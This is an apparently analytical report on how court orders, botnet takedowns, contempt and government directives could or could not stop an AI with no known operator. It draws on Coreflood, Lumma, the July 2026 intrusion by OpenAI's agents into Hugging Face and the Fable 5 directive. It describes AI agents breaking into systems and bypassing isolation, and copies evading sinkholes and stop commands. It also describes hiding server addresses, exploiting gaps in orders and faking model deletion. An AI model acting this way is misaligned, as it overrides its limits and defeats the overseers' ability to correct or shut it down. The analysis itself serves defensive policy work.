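On April 13, the substitute servers received nearly 800,000 requests, according to CIO's *Court order cripples Coreflood botnet, says FBI*. The *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reports that by April 22 the daily number had fallen by nearly 90% for computers in the United States and by more than 75% for those abroad. One computer could restart several times a day and send a request each time, so the number of requests may exceed the number of computers. Some of the drop may also be because April 22 was Good Friday, when many office computers would have been off.

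Computers abroad never received the stop command, so something else must explain most of the fall in the foreign figure. The government mainly attributed it to Coreflood no longer being able to update itself, which gave antivirus companies time to recognize the latest version. If that is right, taking the servers away did more to shrink the botnet than the stop command did. The command still helped victims while they cleaned up. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers and could repair them without also having to fight an ongoing theft.

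The judge granted a preliminary injunction that let the government continue. With written permission from the computers' owners, the government also began sending a command to remove Coreflood. It eventually removed the program from 19,000 computers, and the botnet shrank by more than 95%, as Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle* reported. Coreflood doesn't seem to have returned on a large scale.

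This success depended partly on a weakness in Coreflood's old software. It did not check that commands came from its controllers, so it accepted them from any server at the right address. Many newer botnets do check, according to Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011).

### Takedowns in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft used the same procedure on a much larger scale in May 2025, against about 2,300 domains used by Lumma, a password-stealing program that its makers rented to other criminals. Microsoft had counted more than 394,000 infected Windows computers in the two months to May 16. It filed its complaint in a federal court in Georgia on May 13 and announced the takedown on May 21, so the court and the registries took no more than eight days.

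On May 19, the Justice Department seized two websites where Lumma's customers logged in. The next day, Lumma's administrators told customers about three replacements, and the department seized those on May 21. In July, the security company Trend Micro reported that attacks using Lumma had returned to nearly their earlier level. They fell again in the autumn, after anonymous accounts published personal details of people said to run the business. That exposure may have hurt Lumma more than the loss of its domains.

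Google sued the unknown operators of Lighthouse in New York on November 12, 2025. Lighthouse sold kits for sending fake text messages about unpaid tolls or missed parcels, and Google said these had reached more than a million victims. A day later, Google announced that the service had shut down. The operators told customers that their cloud server had been blocked because of complaints, which suggests that a hosting company acted before the lawsuit had progressed far. Customers could still buy a similar kit elsewhere, and in December Google sued over another kit, Darcula.

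In January 2026, Microsoft announced lawsuits in the United States and Britain against RedVDS, which rented out virtual computers from $24 a month. Fraudsters had used them to imitate suppliers and redirect payments, and Microsoft linked the service to about $40 million of reported US losses since March 2025. Roughly ten months passed between the first of those losses and the seizure of RedVDS's main domains. It is unclear how many customers moved to another provider.

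An AI with no known operator would want a hosting provider that asked few questions. RedVDS was such a provider, but it rented its servers from hosting companies in several Western countries. A court might therefore reach an uncooperative host through the more reputable company that supplies its servers.

### When the operator rebuilds

How much a takedown achieves depends on how quickly the operator can replace what it loses. Suppose the operator needs R days to set up a replacement, and the defenders need T days to find and disable it. If both sides keep going, the network works for

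T / (T + R)

of the time. For Lumma's login pages that week in May, R and T were each about a day, which gives 50%. Against an AI that needed only an hour to set up each replacement, the same defenders would leave the network working 96% of the time.

Defenders can shorten T by getting permission in advance. After Microsoft first sued a group of Russian military hackers in 2016, it set up a procedure with the court for quick decisions on new domains. By April 2022 it had used that procedure 15 times to seize more than 100 domains. In the Necurs case of 2020, Microsoft worked out how the botnet's software generated domain names and predicted more than six million it would try over the next 25 months. Registries could then block those names before anyone registered them. But the prediction was possible only because Necurs followed a fixed formula, and the takedown came after eight years of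 tracking and planning.

Some networks don't depend on a domain. Google sued the operators of Glupteba, a botnet of about a million Windows computers, in December 2021. If the computers lost contact with their servers, they could look up a new address hidden in bitcoin transactions. No registry controls the blockchain, so no court could order anyone to remove the address. Google reported a 78% fall in infected computers, but researchers found a new Glupteba campaign that had begun the following June. An AI could easily hide its server addresses the same way.

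### What a faster judge would have changed

Perez cites Waledac and Coreflood to argue that a fast judge can't remove the time spent on detection and investigation, and the dates strongly support this. In Waledac, the judge ruled in less than a day after an investigation that took months. Coreflood had operated for nearly a decade, and a security researcher had traced 378,000 infected computers by 2008, according to Krebs on Security. The court then needed about a day, so an instant ruling would have shortened the response by far less than one percent.

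The formula gives the same result. If the investigation takes 90 days, the court takes one day and the operator rebuilds in one day, the network works about 99% of the time. That figure barely changes if the judge rules in an hour instead of a day.

But Perez's point is weaker after the first order. Once a court has accepted the evidence that a particular group runs a network, the claimant only has to show that a new domain belongs to the same group. The court then accounts for more of the delay, which is why Microsoft wanted a standing procedure. If investigators can recognize a new server within an hour but a judge takes a day to rule, most of the delay comes from the court.

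Court orders can also shorten the search. A sinkhole shows investigators where the infected machines are, and Microsoft learned more about Waledac's real size by running one. A judge can also require a hosting company to hand over a customer's payment details and connection records, which may lead to the next server. In a long contest, investigators may therefore find other servers through an early order against one, whereas Perez treats finding the point of intervention as a step before the court acts.

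Nobody can apply for either kind of order until somebody detects the problem, and an AI that stole computing time without causing visible damage might go undetected for much longer than a botnet that sends a billion emails a day.

### The July 2026 clock

The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how these delays might look with an AI. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* provides the dates for Hugging Face's side, and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* provides those for OpenAI's.

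| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | The agents take the first outside action that Hugging Face later recovered, at 02:28 UTC |
| Saturday 11 | They enter Hugging Face's main systems |
| Monday 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| Thursday 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion; OpenAI contacts it, not yet aware that its own agents were responsible |
| Sunday 19 | OpenAI finds an attack on one of its internal systems and starts cancelling the affected passwords and keys |
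| Monday 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face again and realizes that the two incidents are the same |

The intrusion lasted about four days, two of them inside Hugging Face's main systems. Perez says OpenAI traced it in four days, but that is true only if the count starts with the public announcement on July 16. OpenAI took a week to trace it after Hugging Face cut off access.

A court could not have helped in the first four days, because nobody who might have applied to one understood what was happening. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published that Thursday, dates the detection only to "earlier this week", which probably means the Monday when the company cut off access. OpenAI had the agents on its own computers and could have noticed sooner. A review by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, starts with events on July 7, according to Fortune (2026), so there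 may have been warning signs two days before the agents' first recorded action outside those computers.

Suppose Hugging Face had detected the agents as soon as they entered its main systems on Saturday. Its engineers might have spent a day tracing the outside machines the agents were using. Lawyers could have applied for a court order on Sunday, and a judge might have ruled that night. If the hosting companies had acted within a few hours, the order would have taken effect on Monday, the same day Hugging Face removed the agents without one. By then the agents would have been inside for about two days, and Willison reports that they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator control over several groups of Hugging Face's servers.

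From Monday the 13th, Hugging Face could have sued John Does to find out who was responsible. A judge might have ordered a hosting company to identify the customer behind one of the machines, but hosts often get a week or more to answer such a demand. OpenAI would probably have worked out who was responsible before the host answered. If the customer's account had been stolen, the host's answer might also have identified the wrong person.

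An order would have been more useful if Hugging Face had failed to keep the agents out, or if the agents had moved on to machines whose owners weren't paying attention. Neither seems to have happened. The agents also came from a company that cooperated once it understood its role. Without such a company, the search for the source would have continued after July 20 and might never have ended.

### An AI with no known operator

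An AI running on rented servers would depend on many of the same businesses as a botnet. Hosting companies could disconnect its machines, registries could redirect its domains, and banks or exchanges could block the accounts it paid from. A claimant could ask for all of this in one sealed application, as Microsoft does, provided investigators had found the servers and the hosts would obey a US court.

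Perez points out that a language model only produces text, and a separate, conventional program turns that text into actions by using passwords, accounts and connections. People can disable these by ordinary means, whatever text the model produces. A judge would only need to order a company to close an account, without having to understand the model's goals or order the model to do anything.

The size of large AI models also helps the defenders. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) needs about 500 gigabytes of memory even when compressed, while many home computers have 16 gigabytes. Waledac could run unnoticed on an office PC, but a large AI needs specialized machines, which are usually in data centres and have owners who monitor their electricity bills. This advantage will shrink if smaller models become capable enough. In *The Rogue Replication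 Threat Model* (2024), Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR also argued that AIs could spread themselves over many small hidden clusters, which authorities would struggle to shut down.

Cutting off communication would achieve much less against copies of a capable AI than it does against a botnet. A hijacked computer that receives no instructions may still do some harm, as Coreflood showed, but it can't make a new plan, as an AI copy could. The copy might continue with work that the copies had divided up beforehand, and look for the others later. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but set up their own message board, so defenders shouldn't assume that copies need a fixed meeting place.

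Defenders also couldn't rely on a sinkhole to count the copies. Microsoft could list Waledac's infected machines because those machines contacted addresses that Microsoft had seized. A copy that didn't contact a seized address would stay off the list, and a court can't order a host to disconnect a machine that nobody has identified.

The Coreflood method of sending a stop command would work only if the AI accepted the command. Some current agents are careless about whose commands they accept. Perez describes one that wiped its own files and shut down when a stranger who had copied its owner's display name told it to. But a misaligned AI that wanted to keep running would have reason to ignore such a message, even from its real owner.

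If no human stood behind the AI, there would also be nobody to arrest or expose. The actions against Levashov and the people behind Lumma succeeded, as far as they did, partly because humans can be frightened or jailed. A judge might even doubt whether a case against John Does had a defendant. American law partly addresses this by sometimes letting the government sue property itself, including computers used in a crime. But in *Amazon v. Perplexity* the Ninth Circuit took the view that the hacking law covers only people, so it is unclear whether a break-in that no person intended is a crime.

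The largest difference between a botnet and an AI is what happens to the machines that a takedown misses. Coreflood's operators didn't rebuild from the remaining infected computers, and antivirus software gradually cleaned them. Copies of an AI might earn or steal enough to rent replacements. If the surviving copies doubled every week, a takedown that removed 90% of them would set them back a little over three weeks, and one that removed 99% would set them back less than seven. The delay could be much longer if there weren't enough spare chips to rent. Defenders would need to use that time to find the remaining copies and persuade the companies that rent out chips to check who their new customers are.

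## Who carries out a court order, and what happens when it is ignored

Courts have few staff for digital work. A US marshal can seize a yacht or arrest a person, but can't edit a registry's records or close an account at a cloud provider. Hosting companies and registries cut off the Waledac and Coreflood botnets on judges' orders, although nobody had accused those companies of anything.

### Whom an order binds

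Under Rule 65(d)(2), a federal injunction or TRO binds the defendant, its staff, its lawyers, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them, as long as they know about the order. An email is enough notice.

The words "active concert" cover only some of the businesses whose services a defendant uses. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a family had won an injunction against two people who posted defamatory claims about them online. The posters never responded, so the family asked the court to make the website Ripoff Report remove the posts. A federal appeals court refused, because the site had done nothing to help the posters since the injunction except leave the posts up. In 2015, by contrast, a New York judge held that an order against imitators of the music site Grooveshark also bound Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds them up, because Cloudflare knew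 about the order and was still helping the imitators reach their users. A cloud provider that kept an AI's servers running after receiving an order would be in much the same position as Cloudflare.

A claimant can also ask the judge to name the intermediary in the order. The 1789 All Writs Act lets federal judges require third parties to help carry out other orders if the burden is reasonable, but its limits are unsettled. In February 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the FBI dropped its request six weeks later because it had found another way in. An order telling a company to close an account would be less open to legal challenge than one telling it to build a tool for finding an escaped model.

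Claimants turn to intermediaries because, as Perez explains, a few companies control access for many others. In *Google Spain* (2014), a man complained that searches for his name led to a twelve-year-old newspaper notice about a matter long resolved. The European Union's highest court held that people in his position could make Google remove the link, even if the newspaper could lawfully keep the notice online. One order to a search engine can replace dozens of orders to separate websites, but it leaves the original pages online.

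Intermediaries also stop AI systems without a court order. In Perez's count of 241 interruptions, a platform or cloud provider cut off the system 34 times, and technical safeguards inside the system did so 32 times.

### Civil and criminal contempt

A judge uses civil contempt to make someone obey a court order, or to compensate the person harmed by the disobedience. To force compliance, the judge usually imposes a fine that grows until the person obeys. In early 2023 Twitter missed a deadline to give prosecutors data from Donald Trump's account, and a judge set a fine of $50,000 for the first day, doubling each day after. Twitter complied within three days and owed $350,000. Twenty days would have cost it more than $52 billion, so even a very rich company could not have refused for long.

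The claimant has to show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant broke the order. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), a bankruptcy case, the Supreme Court said a judge shouldn't find civil contempt if there is a fair ground of doubt about whether the order prohibited the conduct. Inability to comply is also a defence, unless the defendant caused it.

Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience. It requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt that someone wilfully broke a clear order. The judge normally asks the Justice Department to prosecute, and must appoint another lawyer if the department refuses. The president can pardon anyone convicted in a federal court.

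People generally have to obey an order until a court lifts it, even if they think it is unlawful. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld jail sentences for civil rights marchers who had ignored a constitutionally doubtful injunction without first challenging it in court.

### Serving an order on an AI

If an AI operated through a company, the claimant would serve the company's registered agent, the person or firm listed to receive legal papers. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that many states let limited liability companies keep their owners' names private, but that a Delaware corporation's directors must be human. A judge could therefore threaten the directors with jail, but they might not control the AI. If they had never held the passwords, they could honestly tell the judge that they couldn't comply, and the claimant would need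 a receiver or an order against the company's bank and cloud provider.

A known developer is much easier to deal with. Its lawyers could receive the order by email, and its engineers could shut off the model within minutes. But the developer can shut off only the copies on machines it controls. If it had published the model for anyone to download, or if somebody had stolen a copy, those copies would keep running even if the developer fully obeyed the order.

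If an AI has no known operator, the claimant can sue John Does but can serve only intermediaries. A court order probably couldn't bind the AI itself, because Rule 65 refers to "persons" and the Ninth Circuit has called Perplexity's shopping assistant "a tool, not a person", though in a case about a different statute. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that current technical standards can establish that an AI agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes a public registry that ties each agent to a legal person. An AI hiding from courts would not register, and the paper lists participants outside its framework as a limitation.

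Anthropic reported in October 2026 that AI models may be able to copy themselves without a data centre. If so, a claimant might have to serve court papers on thousands of people who didn't know their computers were involved.

### *J.G.G. v. Trump*

A court order can fail even when the defendant is in the courtroom. On March 14, 2025, President Trump secretly signed a proclamation under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, to deport Venezuelans his administration accused of belonging to a gang. Lawyers sued the next day in Washington. Judge James Boasberg first protected the five men named in the suit from deportation, then called a 5 p.m. hearing about everyone else the proclamation covered.

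Drew Ensign, the government's lawyer, couldn't say whether any flights were planned. Two planes took off during a break meant to let him find out, according to Law Dork's *D.C. Circuit Trump appointees again block contempt inquiry into Alien Enemies Act*. At about 6:45 p.m. Boasberg extended the TRO to the whole group and told Ensign that people already in the air had to be returned. He issued a written order about forty minutes later. The planes flew on to El Salvador, which held the men in a high-security prison for months. They were freed that July under a deal with Venezuela, and no court had forced their return.

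The two sides disagree about what Boasberg had ordered. The administration said the planes had already left US airspace, and it later identified Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, as the official who decided not to bring the men back. Boasberg found probable cause that the government had committed criminal contempt. Cole (2026), in *Court orders DC judge to end criminal contempt inquiry into Trump officials*, reports that Erez Reuveni, a former Justice Department lawyer, has alleged that a senior official told colleagues that month that the administration intended to ignore court orders.

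In April 2025 the Supreme Court cancelled the TRO because the men should have sued in Texas, where they had been held. Boasberg replied that a later ruling didn't excuse earlier disobedience, which is the rule from the Birmingham case. The contempt inquiry then went back and forth between him and the appeals court:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Boasberg finds probable cause; appeals judges pause the inquiry |
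| August 8, 2025 | A panel of three appeals judges cancels his finding, 2–1 |
| November 14, 2025 | The full appeals court leaves that ruling in place, but a majority says he may continue |
| December 8, 2025 | Boasberg orders Ensign and Reuveni to testify |
| December 12, 2025 | Appeals judges halt the testimony at the government's request |
| April 14, 2026 | The panel orders him to end the inquiry, 2–1 |
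| September 29, 2026 | The full court hears the case again |

In the April 2026 ruling, the majority called the inquiry "a clear abuse of discretion", as CBS News' *Appeals court shuts down criminal contempt probe over deportation flights of Venezuelan* reported. The majority reasoned that the order did not address transferring custody of the men and was therefore too unclear to support criminal contempt. Justin Walker, one of the two judges, added that Boasberg had never strictly required the planes to turn around. Walker wrote that keeping everyone on board after landing would have been equally acceptable, according to The Western Journal's *Appeals Court Slaps Down Judge Boasberg's Targeting of Trump Admin*, though the government didn't do that either.

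In an 80-page dissent, Judge Michelle Childs warned that the ruling would weaken trial judges' power to enforce their orders. In *Chief Judge Boasberg's Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove*, Lederman (2026) argued that the panel had in effect condoned a plot by senior officials to disable judicial review. At the September hearing, a Justice Department lawyer told the full court that investigating crimes is a job for prosecutors. The judges often seemed deeply sceptical of the government's case but didn't indicate when they would rule, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe over Trump administration deportation* (2026).

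The planes took a few hours to carry the men out of Boasberg's reach, and more than eighteen months later the courts were still arguing about whether he could investigate. An AI company would find it harder to hold out this long than the executive branch, which employs the prosecutors who normally bring contempt charges and the marshals who make arrests. But an AI company could use the argument about custody. If an order told a developer to stop running a model and didn't mention copies, the developer might give one to a partner abroad and later claim that the order hadn't covered it.

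### *Epic v. Apple*

In September 2021 a California judge rejected nine of the ten claims that Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, had brought against Apple. Epic won the tenth, under California's unfair competition law, and the judge ordered Apple to let app developers tell customers how to pay outside its App Store. Appeals delayed the injunction until January 2024, and Apple didn't openly refuse to obey it.

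Apple then permitted the links, but charged a 27% commission on purchases made through them instead of its usual 30%. It also restricted where the links could appear and added a warning screen, which the judge later found Apple had designed to put customers off. She held Apple in civil contempt on April 30, 2025, more than three and a half years after she issued the injunction and over fifteen months after it took effect. She also barred Apple from charging any commission on outside purchases.

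The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but narrowed the remedy. The injunction hadn't mentioned commissions. Perez notes that in June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a company can be in contempt for conduct that violates an injunction's "spirit" but isn't mentioned in its text.

If the Court sides with Apple, a defendant could exploit each gap in an order until a judge closed it. An AI behind a company could compare thousands of possible workarounds with the order's wording in an afternoon and choose the one that would take longest to litigate. Judges could respond with broader orders, but these are more likely to be too vague to enforce.

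### Taking a company's word

Sometimes the judge or agency can't tell whether the defendant has obeyed. In the Everalbum case, the FTC ordered the company to delete its users' photos and "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" from the data, so that it couldn't keep the face-recognition models it had built from the photos. But the FTC had only the company's sworn statement that it had deleted the models.

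The FTC's 2024 order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, relied on a sworn statement too, but also banned the company from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. The ban is easier to check than the deletion because customers and employees can see some of what happens in a store.

A compressed 500-gigabyte model would take less than seven minutes to copy over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, and Everalbum had ninety days to comply. An inspector could examine the company's machines and logs but couldn't prove that no copy existed elsewhere. Perez adds that a copy trained a little further may be hard to recognize. He thinks an agency might learn to check deletions through long supervision, while a court that issues a single order may lack the access and expertise.

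The threat of perjury also deters only the human who signs. An honest executive could rely on the company's records to swear that a model was gone, without knowing that the model had altered them.

### Orders beyond the border

Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, sued a former distributor, Datalink, for selling Equustek's designs as its own. Datalink ignored the court's orders, left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed hundreds of its pages from the Canadian version of its search engine, but Datalink put its products on new pages. In 2014 a judge ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order in 2017. Google had done nothing wrong, but it had to act because it was the only party the court could effectively reach.

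Google then persuaded a federal judge in California that it didn't have to obey the Canadian order in the United States. The EU's highest court took a narrower view than Canada's in *Google v. CNIL* (2019). France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, had fined Google €100,000 for removing links only from its European sites instead of worldwide. The court held that EU law didn't require worldwide removal, but it left national authorities free to order it in some cases.

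A cloud company with offices in Canada probably could not ignore a Canadian judge's order to close an AI's account in every country. But a court elsewhere might order it to keep the account open, particularly if the AI's company had paying customers there. The cloud company would then have to disobey one of the courts. It would be even simpler for the AI to move to a provider with no business in Canada.

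### Punishing something that doesn't mind

All these sanctions fall on people and companies. The legal scholar Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts they would work on an AI directly. An AI agent doesn't by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a jail sentence would deter it. Disgrace may not bother it either. Switching it off could be expensive if people depended on it, or impossible if it could resist.

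Developers might try to build in the missing motives, but Kolt thinks this could backfire. An AI that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with whoever it worked for. One that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown, the most useful sanction anyone has.

Companies don't feel fear or shame either, but they respond to fines, mainly because their managers and owners care about the money. Their example therefore gives little reason to expect fines to work if an AI makes the decisions.

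#### AI that obeys the law without being threatened

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving AI agents legal duties of their own and designing them to refuse illegal actions. An agent trained this way would obey an injunction because the law required it to, whatever the penalty and even if it was sure it could escape.

The proposal depends on the training having worked, but a misaligned AI might have learned to obey only while someone was watching. The agent would also have to tell real orders from forged ones, and people have already sent Google fake court orders to get search results removed. It would have to interpret unclear orders too, and even judges disagreed in *J.G.G.* about what an order required.

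#### Companies that have something to confiscate

Arbel and colleagues would keep the sanctions and give the AI property that a court could take. They propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, owned by humans and run by AIs. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate linking it to the company. Its owners would not normally be personally liable for its debts.

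Their answer to Kolt's problem is that an AI can need money without liking it, because almost any goal requires resources and an AI can't run without computing power. A judge who took an A-corp's money or servers would make its goals harder to achieve, so the AIs in charge would have a reason to avoid breaking the law.

The certificate is there so that punishment falls on the right AI. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to a case of identical twins, Anna and Betty, in which Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. They argue that registration must be compulsory because a dishonest AI would lie about its identity and some of its customers would prefer not to ask. Businesses that dealt with an AI without checking its certificate could become jointly liable for the harm it caused.

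The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, which he expects would be useful mainly for crime. Others worry about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to misbehave, and an A-corp would help it gain that strength. Arbel and colleagues reply that misaligned AIs would gather resources anyway, and that it is better if they do so where courts can see and confiscate those resources. They also expect other A-corps to help defend the legal order, because they benefit from its stability. They concede that their plan wouldn't solve alignment by itself.

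#### Rights as something to lose

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AIs should have the right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. An AI that expected to gain from years of peaceful trade with humans would lose those gains if it attacked them.

A simple inequality shows what this can and can't achieve. Suppose that an AI values its lawful position at V. It could instead break the law and try to escape, with a probability q of getting something worth W and otherwise losing everything. If it goes by expected value, it will obey only when

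V > qW.

If W is twenty times V, the AI will obey as long as it thinks its chance of escape is below 5%. Giving it rights that double V would raise that threshold to 10%. But the rights might also help it escape, since it could use its new property to rent servers abroad. If its chance of escape rose from 4% to 12%, an AI that had been obeying the law would now break it. The same objection applies to A-corps.

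If an AI is certain it will escape, q is 1, and confiscation makes no difference because the AI expects to keep whatever it takes. Rights would then work only if peaceful trade was worth more to the AI than everything it could seize. That might be true of an AI that had modest goals or needed human workers for a long time, but humans would have trouble checking whether their AI was like that.

An AI could be wrong about its chances, and courts can affect them. Bankers and data centre managers value money and freedom, so the threat of contempt still works on them. A rule requiring cloud providers to check an A-corp's certificate before renting it servers would make escape harder, whatever the AI wanted. The rule would do much less against an AI that had already moved to stolen computers, or to a country whose courts and cloud providers didn't cooperate.

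## Government orders issued without a court, and courts that block them

A government agency can sometimes stop a company with an administrative order. The company must obey while it challenges the order's lawfulness, so the harmful activity stays stopped unless the company wins. A claimant who needs an injunction has to persuade a court first, and the activity continues in the meantime.

Agencies have such powers only where a legislature has granted them, and the grants differ a great deal, as Perez shows. A US workplace inspector who finds workers in imminent danger can't close the plant, so the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court to do it. The Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own emergency order under the Clean Air Act, lasting up to 60 days, if suing first isn't practical. EU law requires national authorities to shut an industrial site whose safety measures are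 seriously deficient.

A company that objects can usually sue the agency afterwards. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US judge can cancel an agency's decision if it was arbitrary or went beyond the agency's powers. The company can also ask for a TRO or preliminary injunction against the order, but then the company itself has to pass the four-part *Winter* test.

### The order against Fable 5

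In June 2026 Anthropic released its most capable model in two versions. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, to a small group of infrastructure providers and organizations that defend computer systems. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. This was the same model with filters that sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the White House that its researchers had got past Fable's filters. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The rest happened within about a day:

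| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, June 11, evening | Amazon shares its report with officials |
| Friday, June 12, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a written export-control directive |
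| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |

Anthropic received the written order nearly three hours after the 90 minutes ran out. Politico, as relayed by Digital Today, also reported that the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily before it imposed controls, and that Anthropic refused.

The directive covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). As Anthropic described it, the directive did not require the company to switch the models off, so American staff could apparently have kept using them internally. If the worry had been a misaligned AI, those internal copies might have been more dangerous than the public ones, because they would have been closer to Anthropic's own systems.

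#### The government's grounds

The government has not published the directive, so most of its case comes from officials who spoke to reporters. They described the bypass as a national security threat. Nolan (2026) reports that they also feared cyberattacks and unauthorized access from China. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not raise the same concern because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. The official added that any model at that level would have to go through the administration first, so that the government could strengthen its own defences.

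Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the company had dismissed the bypass as isolated, and that the government would never have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. Officials claimed in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity. But that order created only a voluntary framework, and Perez finds that it provided no legal basis for the directive.

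There is a reasonable case for what the officials did. The company that warned them had the expertise to judge the problem and a financial interest in Anthropic's success. The model was already public, and its developer had refused to pause. Waiting would give attackers more time if the warning was right, while the government could lift the order if the warning was wrong, and most of the damage would then be commercial.

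#### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a general way to break them. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet prevent every narrow bypass. It argued that if one such bypass justified a recall, no leading company could release a new model.

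Anthropic also objected to the procedure. The letter gave no specifics about the security concern, and the government had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. The researchers had asked the questions that people defending a computer system would ask. Moussouris is an outside expert, although Anthropic chose to show her the report. Anthropic was judging its own product while losing sales. It later trained a filter that blocked the technique, so there was something it could fix. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi concluded that there had been no jailbreak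 at all, but still thought that Anthropic should have taken Fable down and that the White House needs this power when it has a good reason to use it.

#### The legal basis and the return

The most likely legal basis for the directive is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but those letters concerned particular customers, while the Anthropic directive covered every foreigner in the world. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export controls of this kind.

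Anthropic negotiated over the directive instead of challenging it in court, which would have been difficult. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so the company would have needed to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or breached the Constitution. It would also have been suing officials whose cooperation it needed to get its product back.

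On June 26 the government let some organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access returned worldwide on July 1, nearly 19 days after the shutdown, without a court ruling.

The episode also affected companies that had received no order. OpenAI protested but delayed GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, although its agreements with the government were voluntary. One person told Axios that the directive had created "a de-facto licensing regime".

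The Fable order worked far faster than any contested injunction against an AI company. Amazon needed 125 days to get an order against Perplexity, which never took effect, but only about a day to get Fable withdrawn. This was partly because Anthropic obeyed within hours and partly because the process skipped the steps in which somebody tests the evidence.

### Grounding the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have used this kind of power for longer and under clearer rules. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. China grounded the aircraft on March 11. The European regulator and others followed on March 12, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on March 13.

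The FAA's order took effect immediately and allowed only aircraft already in the air to finish their flights. The agency had not yet established what caused the second crash. Unlike a private claimant under *Winter*, it didn't have to prove to a judge that another crash was likely.

The FAA let the aircraft fly for four and a half months after the crash in Indonesia before issuing its order. An agency that can act within a day still has to decide that one accident is a reason to act. China issued its order two days before the FAA did, which suggests that regulators looking at much the same facts can disagree about whether to act.

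The FAA lifted its ban on the aircraft in November 2020, after 20 months. Before the aircraft could return to service, Boeing had to change the software, and the FAA had to review the changes and specify new training for pilots. Perez points out that AI law has no counterpart to this sequence of halt, investigation, repair and conditional return. Fable went through a shortened version, but only because Anthropic and the government negotiated it.

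A regulator can also order something less than a grounding. When the US road safety agency recalled just over two million Teslas in 2023 because of their Autosteer feature, the remedy was a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and no car had to leave the road. A similar order for an AI might remove one ability, such as using passwords without supervision, and leave the rest of the service running. This would be easier for an agency to justify than a complete shutdown, but the agency would have to trust the developer, or the AI, to accept the update honestly.

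### Blocking assets through sanctions

Governments can freeze money in the same way. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control publishes a list of people and organizations under sanctions. As soon as a person or organization is listed, American banks must block its property and Americans must generally stop dealing with it. The Treasury needs no judge's approval and gives no advance warning. Unlike an English freezing order, the block isn't limited to the value of a claim, and the Treasury promises no compensation if it was wrong. The target can ask the Treasury to remove it from the list, or sue.

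To use this power, the president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes mostly from abroad, and the property must involve some foreign interest. The statute would generally not cover an AI that worked through an American company with American owners. An AI that used a foreign shell company would be easier to sanction, if someone had connected the company to the AI.

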